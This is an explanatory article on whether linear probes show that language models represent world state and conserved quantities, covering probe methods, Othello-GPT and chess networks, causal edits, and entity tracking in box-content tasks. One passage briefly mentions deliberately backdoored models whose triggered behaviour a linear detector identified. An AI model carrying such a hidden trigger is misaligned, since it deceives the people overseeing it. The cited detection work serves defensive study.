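# Can Linear Probes Show That Language Models Represent World State and Conserved Quantities?

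## What a linear probe measures and what it may be taken to show

A linear probe is a linear formula that researchers use to find out what information a neural network's internal activity contains. They run the network as usual, record the numbers it computes on the way to its output, and fit the formula to predict some fact of interest from those numbers. If the formula also works on inputs that were not used to fit it, the fact was recoverable from the network's internals. Probes have recovered the positions of the pieces on an Othello board from a network trained only on lists of moves. Researchers now apply the same method to language models that read stories, count things or carry out long tasks on a computer.

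Many such tasks contain a quantity that should stay constant while others change, such as the total held in a set of accounts when money only moves between them. A probe seems a natural way to test whether a language model tracks that total. How much a good score proves depends on exactly what the probe recovers and from where.

### From tokens to hidden states

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, whose standard form Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and every layer adds two things to the vector at each position. An attention module adds information that it gathers from other positions. A multi-layer perceptron,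 or MLP, which works on one position at a time, then adds the result of a nonlinear transformation. Leaving aside a rescaling step, each layer computes

new h = old h + attention output + MLP output.

The vector at any depth therefore equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added to it. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one token position and one layer is a hidden state. After the last layer, a linear map turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model samples the next token using those scores.

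In language models of this kind, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The hidden state at the end of the third sentence depends only on the first three sentences, so we can ask what information the model has available at each point in a story. In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, Liu (2026) compares the hidden state at each sentence's closing punctuation mark with the facts that hold at that point.

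An agent, meaning a language model that acts on some environment through commands or tools, also works from a text, but one that grows as it goes. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, an early recipe for such agents, write the context at step t as

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where each o is an observation that the environment returned and each a is an action that the model took. The model's own written reasoning joins the same sequence. He (2026), in *Context engineering*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, describes how tool results, reasoning and user messages pile up in this way until they reach the limit on tokens. One complete run of a game, story or agent task is an episode, made up of steps. Taking the hidden state at the last token of each step gives a series of snapshots of the episode, and *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) fits probes to such snapshots to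 tell successful runs from failing ones.

### The probe and its scores

The name and the usual formula come from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which fitted linear classifiers at many points in image classification networks to predict an image's class from the activations there. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probe's error fell from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent after the last block, with almost no increases in between. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the idea back to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

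When the target is a class, the probe computes

softmax(Wh + b),

where h is the hidden state, W is a matrix with one row for each class, and b holds one offset for each class. The product Wh + b yields one score per class. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, which turns them into probabilities. Suppose a probe is to name the fullest of three accounts and its scores come out as 2, 1 and −1. The probabilities are then about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 percent, and the probe names the first account.

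When the target is a number, the probe is w·h + b, a weighted sum of the entries of h plus a constant. For example, with a toy hidden state h = (2, 1, −1), weights w = (10, 5, 0) and b = 15, the prediction is 20 + 5 + 0 + 15 = 40, which might be the balance of one account.

Fitting adjusts only W and b, or w and b. The network stays frozen, which is why Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. A probe for classes minimises cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives the right class. A probe for numbers usually minimises squared error, as in *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), which fits a separate probe for each coordinate of a simulated physical system. Both problems are convex, so fitting cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

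However, a linear probe can fit noise. A real hidden state has thousands of entries, and with that many weights a probe may match its training examples by chance, so it should be judged only by its score on held-out data. The data must be split carefully because neighbouring steps of one episode share most of their text. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) fits probes to hidden states of 2,048 numbers, taken after an agent's first, third, fifth and tenth turns, and keeps all runs of the same task on the same side of the split so that a probe can't do well by recognising the task.

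Three scores are common for probes. Accuracy is the share of held-out cases the probe classifies correctly. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is used for yes-or-no targets and measures the chance that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. For numerical targets, the usual score is R squared, which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the mean. If four held-out balances are 20, 40, 60 and 80 and the probe predicts 30, 40, 50 and 80, its squared errors sum to 200. Guessing the mean of 50 gives 2,000, so R squared is 0.9.

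These scores mean little without a baseline, which is the score that can be reached without the model's learned computation, for instance from the text alone, the position in the episode or an untrained network. Baselines can be surprisingly high. Alain and Bengio found that the random layers of a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits already cut the probe's error from 8 percent to 2 percent.

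Probes are restricted to linear formulas because a sufficiently powerful decoder could work out the fact itself. Given the raw list of transfers, for example, it could compute every account balance without a language model. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed that, under a mild assumption, a model's contextual word vectors contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. A linear probe can only weight its inputs and add them, so its success suggests that the network has already put the fact into an easily readable form. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a lion on the savannah, shown once as a photograph and once as a page of hexadecimal code. The code contains more information, but a person who needs to escape the lion can use only the photograph.

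A probe's failure is harder to interpret. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained a small transformer on modular division and replaced its usual linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The model reached about 95 percent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20 percent, so the hidden states contained the answer in a form that the probe could not decode.

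### World states and conserved quantities

The world state is the set of facts that hold at a given moment in the situation the input describes. In a board game, it is which piece stands on which square. In the stories Liu uses, it is where each person and object is and who holds each object. If Mary picks up a football in the kitchen and walks to the garden, the football is in the garden too, although no sentence states this.

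The text can therefore differ from the world state, though how much depends on the task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) have an agent walk through a grid whose full map is in the prompt, so the model never has to remember where the walls are. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that deletes a file in a computer terminal. The deletion changes the state even if the terminal prints nothing of interest, and an attempt to open the file many turns later has to fail. The model must therefore infer the new state from its own action.

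A conserved quantity is a function Q of the world state s whose value stays the same at every step the task's rules allow, so Q(sₜ₊₁) = Q(sₜ). Suppose three accounts hold 50, 30 and 20. A transfer of 10 from the first to the second leaves 40, 40 and 20. Transfers can change any balance, but the total stays 100 throughout the episode. Another episode might have a different total, such as 250. The total is conserved only under rules that exclude changes such as cash withdrawals and bank fees.

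Unlike a plain constant such as the name of the bank, the total depends on balances that keep changing. A model can have the correct total at the end either by tracking the balances and adding them up or by keeping the number from the beginning.

### Decodable, tracked, used

A probe result may be used to support any of three claims about a quantity. The weakest is that the quantity is decodable, meaning that a probe recovers it on held-out episodes better than a stated baseline. The second is that it is tracked, meaning that the hidden state updates it as the world state changes and does not just carry a copy from the start of the episode. The third is that it is used, meaning that changing it in the hidden state changes the model's output as expected from what the quantity means.

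Suppose a story opens by saying that three accounts hold 100 in total and then lists ten transfers. At the end a probe reads 100, and in other stories it correctly reads 250 or 70, so the total is decodable. Suppose we then replace the ninth transfer with a withdrawal of 5. If the probe still reads 100 afterward, the hidden state held a copy of the opening sentence, and nothing in it tracked the accounts. For ordinary facts, Liu distinguishes copying from tracking by scoring the steps where a fact changes separately from those where it persists, since a stale copy does well only where the fact persists. A conserved quantity is harder to test this way because it does not change until something breaks the rules. We also can't assume that models track state by default. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that the hidden states of the models it examined did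 not consistently encode the global state of a task about objects in boxes.

Suppose instead that the probe's reading does drop to 95 after the withdrawal, and that it also tracks the total through every other breach of the rules. A researcher then edits the hidden state so that the probe reads 60, asks the model for the total, and still gets 95. The answer did not come from the value the probe found; the model may have added up the balances again from the text. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports a similar result. In six models, a running count was linearly readable at the last token of the prompt, but setting it to other values there left the answer unchanged almost everywhere. In the models that did respond to edits, the count influenced the answer from earlier positions in the text, so a negative result of this kind applies only to the place that was edited,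 not to the whole network.

The later claims do not always imply the earlier ones. A model could use the total without tracking it, for example by copying the figure of 100 from the opening sentence and answering from that copy. Editing the copy would change the answer, but the model would answer incorrectly after the first bank fee.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to count as a representation: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Decodability is evidence only for the first condition. A map of Toronto carries information about the streets even if its owner uses it only to soak up spilled milk. Jacqueline Harding,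 in an earlier account that Yetman discusses, also requires that the state be capable of misrepresenting. Yetman rejects this requirement, partly because a mostly wrong map can still guide a driver who keeps to the few roads it shows correctly. The requirement still suggests a useful test for a conserved total. If the total decoded from a hidden state is sometimes wrong, and the model's answer is wrong by the same amount in those episodes, that is better evidence that the model uses the state than a decoded total that is always right.

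How much a probe has to establish depends on its purpose. Barez and colleagues accept decodability as enough for an alarm, and cite a linear detector that identified the triggered behaviour of deliberately backdoored models with an AUC above 0.99. For claims about what a model relies on, they treat probes as a source of hypotheses that must then be tested by intervening on the hidden state. Belinkov had noted five years earlier that the probe and the model are trained separately, and that a correlation between hidden states and a property does not establish that the property plays any part in the model's predictions.

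For conserved quantities, the question is then whether linear probes, alone or with other tests, can show that a language model tracks such a quantity and uses it, or only that the quantity is decodable. In the three accounts example, a probe that outputs 100 at every step may be reading a total that the model maintains, or it may be reading the number from the sentence where it first appeared.

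## Board positions in networks trained on game moves

Tracking is easier to distinguish from copying in board games than in bank accounts. The network receives only a list of moves, and the position changes with every move, so the input never states the current position. Most of the research uses Othello. Two players, Black first, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and all trapped discs then flip to the mover's colour. Discs are never removed, but their colour can change many times.

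### A network that only ever received moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer with hidden states of 512 numbers, trained to predict the next move in an Othello game from the moves so far. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty, and nothing in its input indicates that C4 and C5 are neighbours. One version was trained on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, and another on about 140,000 human championship games, mostly strategic play by strong players. The top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time for the synthetic version and 5.17 percent for the championship version, against 93.29 percent for an untrained network. Memorising games cannot explain this accuracy, because a version trained without any game opening with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves,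 still predicted illegal moves only 0.02 percent of the time.

To look for the board, Li and colleagues fitted a probe for each of the 64 squares, with the classes black, white and empty. They tried linear probes and also nonlinear ones, which were small MLPs with one intermediate layer. These were the lowest error rates at any layer, in percent:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
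| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Synthetic games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The linear probes did only about six points better on the synthetic network than on an untrained one, so Li and colleagues concluded that the board had no simple linear form in the hidden states. The nonlinear probes succeeded, but they still misclassified a quarter of the squares when the network was untrained, so their own power doesn't explain the success. Li and colleagues split the training and test data by individual hidden state, which is a weakness because positions from the same game could appear in both sets. Later work that tested on whole held-out games found similar accuracy, so this probably made little difference.

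They then tested whether the network uses the board. Suppose E6 holds a white disc and the researcher wants the network to proceed as if it were black. Let L be the cross-entropy between the probe's output and the desired board. The edit moves the hidden state x in the direction that reduces L,

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where α is the step size, and repeats this until the probe's output for E6 changes to black. This is the same gradient descent that normally trains a network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the hidden state changes. Li and colleagues edited only the hidden state at the latest move. Editing one layer was not enough, because the next layer draws on unedited information from earlier moves and can restore the old colour. They therefore edited the fourth layer and then every later one.

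If the altered board allows N legal moves, the network's N most likely moves should be those legal moves. The error count is the number of illegal moves on the network's list plus the number of legal moves missing from it. Over 1,000 cases, the edits left an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when the original predictions were scored against the altered board. Each illegal move on the list displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means that at most 6% of the edits left any errors. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the altered board, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game could have supplied the right moves for those boards, so this is good evidence that the network derives legal moves from something very like the board the probe finds.

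### Mine and yours instead of black and white

The linear probes had failed because of how the squares were labelled. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same synthetic network but relabelled each square as mine, yours or empty, where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player about to move. Othello-GPT predicts moves for Black and White alternately, and the rules are the same for both with the colours exchanged, so a move's legality depends on which discs belong to the player making it.

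The difference is visible after two moves. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White starts with discs on D5 and E4. Black opens with C5, which traps and flips D5. White replies with E6, which traps and flips E5.

| Square | After C5, White to move | After E6, Black to move |
|---|---|---|
| D4 | black, yours | black, mine |
| E5 | black, yours | white, yours |

Because the turn passes, the ownership label changes for the disc on D4, which never changes colour, and stays the same for the disc on E5, which flips.

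Now suppose the hidden state contains two numbers relevant to D4. One is m, which is +1 if the disc there is mine and −1 if it is yours. The other is p, which is +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. A linear probe for colour computes am + bp + c and should give a positive score for black and a negative score for white. After C5, D4 has m = −1 and p = −1, and after E6 it has m = 1 and p = 1. It is black both times, so the probe needs

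−a − b + c > 0 and a + b + c > 0.

Adding these gives c > 0. In other games D4 holds a white disc, with m = 1 when White is to move and m = −1 when Black is. For those the probe needs

a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0,

and adding these gives c < 0. No weights satisfy all four conditions. Colour is the product of m and p, which a weighted sum can't compute but a small MLP can. A linear probe for ownership has no such problem, since it only has to read m.

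With the new labels, linear accuracy on 1,000 held-out games rose from 90.9 percent at the earliest layer tested to 99.6 percent near the end of the network. The linear colour probe never exceeded 75 percent. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a later re-analysis, reports that this is lower than the accuracy one would get by ignoring flips. Guessing the most common colour for each square at each point in the game gives 61.8 percent. A linear probe may therefore fail only because its labels don't match how the network represents the fact.

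Editing became simpler too. Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with one addition at each layer,

x′ = x + αw,

where w is the probe's direction for the desired label on the chosen square. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors on average, down from 2.72 without the edit, and emptying a square left 0.02, down from 2.73. Linear addition thus worked at least as well as the earlier method.

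They also found directions for "flipped by the latest move". Subtracting such a direction cut the average error from 1.69 to 0.49 when scored against the board on which that disc had not flipped. Othello-GPT's hidden states change as discs flip, so it does track the board, but it has to work out each position largely afresh from the list of moves. A transformer cannot feed its finished board at one move back into its early layers at the next. Nanda and colleagues point out that chaining updates through the layers would take about as many layers as there are moves, and Othello-GPT has 8 layers for up to 60 moves. A language model that tracked account balances this way would recompute them from the whole list of transfers each time.

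### Decodable in more places than it is used

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained Othello networks with one to eight layers. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, predicted legal moves about 95 percent of the time. Linear probes trained on the mine-and-yours labels recovered much of the board from one-layer networks, and were already 90.8 percent accurate at the first layer of the eight-layer network.

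Each edit started from a position with two possible moves and changed the network's hidden state after one move so that the probe would output the board that follows the other. If the network uses the board, its scores for the next move should resemble those it gives after the other move. Each edit changed one layer, and the results were averaged over 50 games. In the one-layer networks, the edits did not shift the scores in this way. In the eight-layer network, they worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, although probe accuracy was close to its peak there. A network with four layers and one head behaved much like the eight-layer one.

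The likely reason is that the middle layers have already used the board to predict moves, so the copy that remains near the end of the network has little left to influence. Hazineh and colleagues also suggest that late in the game, when few continuations remain, the network may rely on surface statistics instead. Nanda and colleagues had seen signs of such a shortcut, since from about move 30 the correct legal moves could often be read at an earlier layer than the complete board. Their edits still worked in the second half of the game, with an average of 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without an edit. The network apparently has more than one way to find legal moves, at least one of which uses the board.

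The linear directions have more structure than 64 separate probes reveal. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) fitted a probe that learns one vector for each square, one for each label and a shared map that combines them. It matched the linear probes' 99 percent accuracy with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304, and they could recover the separate linear probes from its weights. Editing several squares at once also produced the expected moves with almost no errors. Lee and colleagues searched over edit strengths for every test case, which tends to lower error counts, but the result makes it hard to argue that the network merely reacts to a few isolated squares.

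### Chess, and seven language models

Othello-GPT's best results come from random games, unlike those people play. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained networks on 16 million human chess games written in ordinary notation, one character per token. The larger network, with 16 layers, produced legal moves 99.8 percent of the time. A linear probe classified each square as empty or as one of the six kinds of piece in either colour, 13 classes in all, with 99.6 percent accuracy, against 74.7 percent on an untrained network. Karvonen fitted one set of probes for White's moves and another for Black's. The player to move never changes within a set, so colour and ownership are equivalent and the problem with the product does not arise.

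His edit deleted a piece that the network was about to move by subtracting the probe's vector for that piece on that square. He then sampled five further moves. The edit raised the share of moves that were legal on the board with the piece removed from 40.5 percent to 92 percent. Without it, the illegal moves came mainly from the network continuing to move the missing piece. The edit also unintentionally blurred the decoded positions of other pieces, which may explain some of the remaining errors.

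Karvonen also probed for the players' skill, which stays the same through a game and is never stated in the moves. A linear probe separated players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, though a probe on an untrained network reached 69.3 percent. Adding a vector for high skill to the network raised its win rate against a chess engine from 16.7 to 43.2 percent in games that began with 20 random moves. Skill isn't a conserved quantity in the same sense as the account total, because it is not a function of the board. But the result shows that a hidden state can contain something that is constant through a game and never stated in the input, and that changing it can alter play.

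*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the Othello work to seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on the full synthetic dataset, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1 percent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 percent.

Their evidence about internal states differs from the probes above. They learned a linear map from one model's hidden states to another's for the same games and measured how well the two sets aligned. The similarity was often high, for example 93.1 percent between GPT-2 and BART, an older text model. Yuan and Søgaard regard this as considerably stronger evidence of a learned board than the earlier probes. That claim seems too strong, because two networks that process the same moves could resemble each other if both encode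 the move number or the latest square. Alignment alone also doesn't reveal which player's disc is on each square. The aligned models had trained on only 20,000 games and didn't yet follow the rules reliably, with 27 to 38 percent of their predictions on synthetic games being illegal.

### A board computed by many local rules

It is uncertain how Othello-GPT computes the board state. A 2024 reverse-engineering report argued that the network adds up many local rules, each right most of the time. The report found no single general procedure for flipping discs, though it could not rule one out. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) quotes an example of such a local rule. One neuron, meaning one of the intermediate numbers inside an MLP, responds when A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, and it shifts the network's representation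 of B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs". The rule does not depend on who owned B4 and C4, so other rules have to outweigh it when it is wrong.

Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules of this kind. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short sequence of yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move, to predict how active the neuron would be. Using at most four questions per prediction, the trees predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 with an R squared above 0.7. Many of these neurons respond to a particular pattern that makes a move legal, such as a diagonal ending at H3.

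Singh and colleagues tested such a description by setting the matching neurons to zero. The move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 5.8 percent of positions where the diagonal made the move legal, and in 1.5 percent where a different line did. When they left out the squares nearest the centre, the figures were 7.7 and 0.76 percent. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe, but in most positions the probability did not fall that far, so other mechanisms must contribute. Singh and colleagues also mention circuits that pass changes of ownership from move to move and do not fit the rule format.

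None of this counts against decodability, and the neurons that turn board patterns into moves support the claim that the network uses the board. It does raise doubt about whether the network tracks the board. A network that followed the rule for flips itself should be right in every position. A network that sums many rules, each usually right, would give the same board in ordinary games but may give a wrong one where the rules' errors fail to cancel. Probe accuracy on ordinary test games therefore does little to distinguish the two. Nanda and colleagues found that accuracy drops toward the end of the game, but they could not tell whether the network fails to compute the full board there or does not need it.

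### Different move orders, same position

Another doubt is whether the network uses the board position when it predicts moves. In Othello the legal continuations depend only on the position and the player to move, so two sequences of moves that lead to the same position should allow the same continuations. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a test called sequence compression, which needs no access to hidden states. The test takes two openings that reach the same position, samples 30 continuations from the network after one opening, and checks whether the network also accepts each of them after the other. The network accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1 percent, and the pair fails if the network rejects any continuation. A companion test, sequence distinction, checks whether the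 network separates different positions by finding continuations that are legal in only one of them.

A model can predict legal next moves almost perfectly while making large errors about the state. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full, and nobody wins. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move more than 99 percent of the time while storing nothing about the board. It makes errors only once a column is full, which happens only in long continuations.

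The synthetic version of Othello-GPT passed the compression test for 98 percent of positions, while the championship version passed for essentially none. When Vafa and colleagues randomly replaced one in ten of each network's moves with another legal move, the synthetic network completed 97 percent of games without an illegal move, while the championship network completed only 5 percent.

The network with the best probe results and the successful edits also passes the behavioural test. The championship network was already a weaker case, since Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes got 9.4 percent of its squares wrong. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object that the compression test depends on an arbitrary probability threshold. That matters for a network trained on strategic play, which may give a legal but poor move a probability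 below 1 percent. But the championship network also fails after moves are replaced, and that failure doesn't depend on the threshold, so its problem is real.

Probe results and behaviour conflict more clearly outside board games. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, built from taxi trips, and fitted linear probes for the current intersection. Probes on the network trained on random routes were 99 percent accurate, but the network passed the compression test for only half of the states. It passed every time when the test covered only the next turn. Probe accuracy was 91 percent for the network trained on shortest routes and 92 percent for the one trained on slightly perturbed versions of them, but their compression scores were 10 and 5 percent.

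These results are compatible because a hidden state can encode both the current intersection and traces of the route that led there, and the output can depend on both. A probe can then decode the location with near-perfect accuracy even though the location alone does not determine the network's behaviour. This weakens the inference from "decodable" to "used as the state of the world". The same test would also work for the three accounts. Two different lists of transfers that end in the same balances should permit the same later transfers, so a model that treats them differently is relying on something besides the balances.

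*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests whether a trained network uses the board position when it learns a new task. It fine-tunes Othello networks on small datasets of randomly generated outputs and examines how they extrapolate to other sequences. Although the networks usually predicted legal moves, their extrapolations did not follow the board position. A network that uses the board position to predict the next move may therefore make little use of it in other tasks.

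### Attacks on chess networks and traces of broken rules

Balogh and Jelasity looked for legal games on which a chess network fails. They trained 24 networks on six datasets, with four training objectives, and had an adversary play White against each. The strongest adversary always chose the legal move that made an illegal reply most likely. Every network made at least one error. The network trained in the standard way on ten million random games predicted legal moves 99.86 percent of the time in ordinary test games, but the adversary forced an error in 97 percent of games. Fewer than half of the games ended in an illegal move, and in the other failures the network wrongly predicted whether the game was over.

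They then tested whether a wrong internal board explained the errors, and found that it mostly didn't. An adversary that chose moves to confuse a linear board probe was much weaker at forcing illegal moves. In the networks trained on the three largest datasets, the illegal moves it did force were legal on the decoded board in only 2 to 19 percent of cases. So the decoded board was usually good enough to rule out the illegal move the network predicted. Training the network and the probe together brought the probe's accuracy to almost 100 percent on the larger datasets but barely reduced the network's errors.

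Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded boards have little causal role in most of the networks. But their probes take only the last layer as input, and Hazineh and colleagues had already found that editing the board there has no effect. Earlier layers could still have used the board. Balogh and Jelasity's results are therefore a reason not to explain a network's moves with last-layer probes, but they don't contradict the results of Li, Nanda and Karvonen, whose edits included the middle layers, where the board does affect the output.

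Some recent work studies the rules that connect positions. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that linear probes on the synthetic Othello-GPT separate legal from illegal moves. The probes also distinguish three kinds of illegal move: those onto occupied squares, those that trap no opposing discs, and those that would have been legal for the other player. A simpler detector uses no labels. It measures how far the hidden state shifts from each move to the next, compares this with typical legal games, and checks for a change around the suspect move. Its AUC was about 0.68 for illegal moves in general and about 0.76 for moves that trap no opposing discs, with considerable overlap between legal and illegal cases.

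This bears directly on conserved totals, where the most informative test is also a case in which a rule is broken. In Othello, at least, a linear probe can detect a rule violation inside a network trained only on legal games. Cao and colleagues have not yet tested whether changing the representation the probe reads changes the network's next move.

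## Whether language models keep world state up to date as they read

Training rewarded Othello-GPT for computing the board after every move, because it had to predict the next legal move each time. Training on ordinary text rarely rewards such regular updates to world state. When Mary takes a football to the garden, the next few words of the story usually don't depend on where the football is. If a question about its location comes later, the model can use attention to draw on all the earlier sentences.

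A model could therefore answer questions about a changing situation in two ways. It could update a full record of the state at every step and read the answer from that record, or it could gather the relevant events from the text only when a question arrives. In the example of the three accounts, a model that updates would have the balances 40, 40 and 20 in its hidden states as soon as it read the first transfer. A model that gathers would have only traces of the transfer sentences until someone asked for a balance. Probing for the balances after each transfer should work on the model that updates and fail on the one that gathers.

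### Correct answers fit both mechanisms

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, gave 48 people and a range of language models short stories in which characters carry objects from place to place, then asked where one object was. People choosing between options were right 79.3 percent of the time. Models were scored on whether they gave the correct place a higher probability than a wrong one. Accuracy in the Pythia family of open models rose from 53.5 percent at 70 million parameters to 89.6 percent at 12 billion, and two models of about 70 billion parameters made almost no errors. But each question concerned a single object, so a model could do well by gathering the relevant information when asked, without keeping track of every object as it read. A 2021 study that linearly decoded the states of objects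 from language models had seemed to settle the question, but Drożdż and Heilbron recount that later work found most of the reported accuracy came from trivial cases.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes updates that overwrite a value from updates that depend on the old one. After an instruction such as x = 4, the model needs only the latest assignment to x. With x = x + 5, every earlier change to x matters, as it does for an account balance after a bank transfer. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna did well when values were overwritten, but their accuracy on increments and swaps fell to chance once prompts reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. This is what one would expect of models that gather the relevant updates when asked, although a model that kept a running record and made occasional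 errors would also get worse with length.

### Probing for the contents of seven boxes

Tang, Zhao and colleagues looked at hidden states directly in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*. Their prompts describe the contents of seven numbered boxes and then list up to 12 operations, each of which puts a new object into a box, removes an object, or moves one to another box. The model then has to complete a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". If Box 1 starts with a peach, then receives a watch and later an apple from Box 0, the model should name all three.

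The researchers fitted separate linear probes to the hidden state at the final "the" for each layer and each of the 100 possible objects. Global probes predicted which box held the object, if any. Local probes predicted only whether the object was in the box the prompt asked about, and mention probes predicted whether the object had been mentioned. Most of the 100 objects are absent from any given prompt, so the researchers also measured accuracy on the mentioned objects alone.

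On those objects, the global probes stayed below 0.3 at every layer of CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model with extra training on code, where chance was about 0.12. The local probes reached nearly 0.9, with chance at 0.5. The mention probes also did well, so the hidden state contained information about which objects had been mentioned but did not organise it by box. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, showed the same pattern. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the contents of one box after they learn which box the question is about.

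The accuracy of 0.9 makes the local probes look better than they are, because if a prompt mentions eight objects and one of them is in the queried box, a probe that always answers "absent" is right 87.5 percent of the time. Recall and precision are more informative. The local probes found 63 percent of the objects that were in the queried box (recall), and 57 percent of the objects they placed there were correct (precision). Tang and colleagues also probed for a box's contents before the question, at the box's number within each operation. Accuracy there was almost the same, at 88 percent, but recall was only 29 percent and precision 13 percent. The question therefore improves the probes' results, but only from poor to moderate.

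The choice of model is also a problem, because the evidence for gathering comes mostly from conditions in which the models often failed. With the prompts used for probing, CodeLlama-13B rarely listed a box's contents exactly. Excluding empty boxes, its best score was 28.5 percent, for boxes affected by two operations. Llama-3.1-70B scored between 26 and 56 percent with the same kind of prompt. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised its score to 91.3 percent for boxes affected by one operation, but the probing experiments did not use worked examples.

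After reading the question, a model might still replay the operations in order through its layers. In that case, the earlier contents of the queried box should be easiest to decode in earlier layers, and the final contents in later ones. Tang and colleagues tested this on prompts that the model answered correctly. The earlier contents were harder to decode than the final ones, but decoding accuracy for both peaked at about the same layers. This fits a model that combines the operations in parallel, because the earlier and final contents share many objects, so a probe for one will partly succeed on the other.

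### What a probe at the last token can rule out

The global probes are good but not conclusive evidence against a simple linear map of all seven boxes at the last token, because the training set had only about 5,000 prompts. If each prompt mentions about ten of the 100 objects, the probe for a given object had thousands of weights to fit from about 500 prompts that mention it, or some 70 for each box. The map could also be nonlinear.

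A more serious possibility is that the record is spread over many positions. A transformer does not have to store the whole state in one vector, because later tokens can attend to whichever position holds the relevant information. The peach's location could be stored at the word "peach", and the contents of Box 1 at the latest mention of Box 1. The weak results at the box numbers are evidence against this, but those probes used only the last layer, and a record in the middle layers could have weakened by then.

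In Liu's stories, a linear probe on one sentence-final hidden state from a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B located objects correctly 42.0 percent of the time. Even a small nonlinear probe located people correctly only 50.9 percent of the time. A decoder that received one hidden state per sentence and kept its own running record of who was where located objects correctly 98.1 percent of the time. However, the same decoder reached 98.5 percent when it received only the current sentence's input vectors, which the model's layers had not yet processed. The decoder could do all the tracking itself, so its success is not evidence that the model tracks locations. The poor result from single hidden states agrees with what Tang and colleagues found, but it again covers only one kind of position and one layer.

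### A tag for removed objects

A model that gathers the objects mentioned together with Box 2 will also find the jar that someone has since taken out, so it has to handle removals somehow. Tang and colleagues found that models process a sentence putting an object into a box in much the same way as the opening description. Attention heads find the earlier mention of the queried box, pass on the position of the object beside it, and copy that object into the answer. By contrast, a sentence removing an object lowered that object in the model's ranking of likely next words, even when the question was about a different box.

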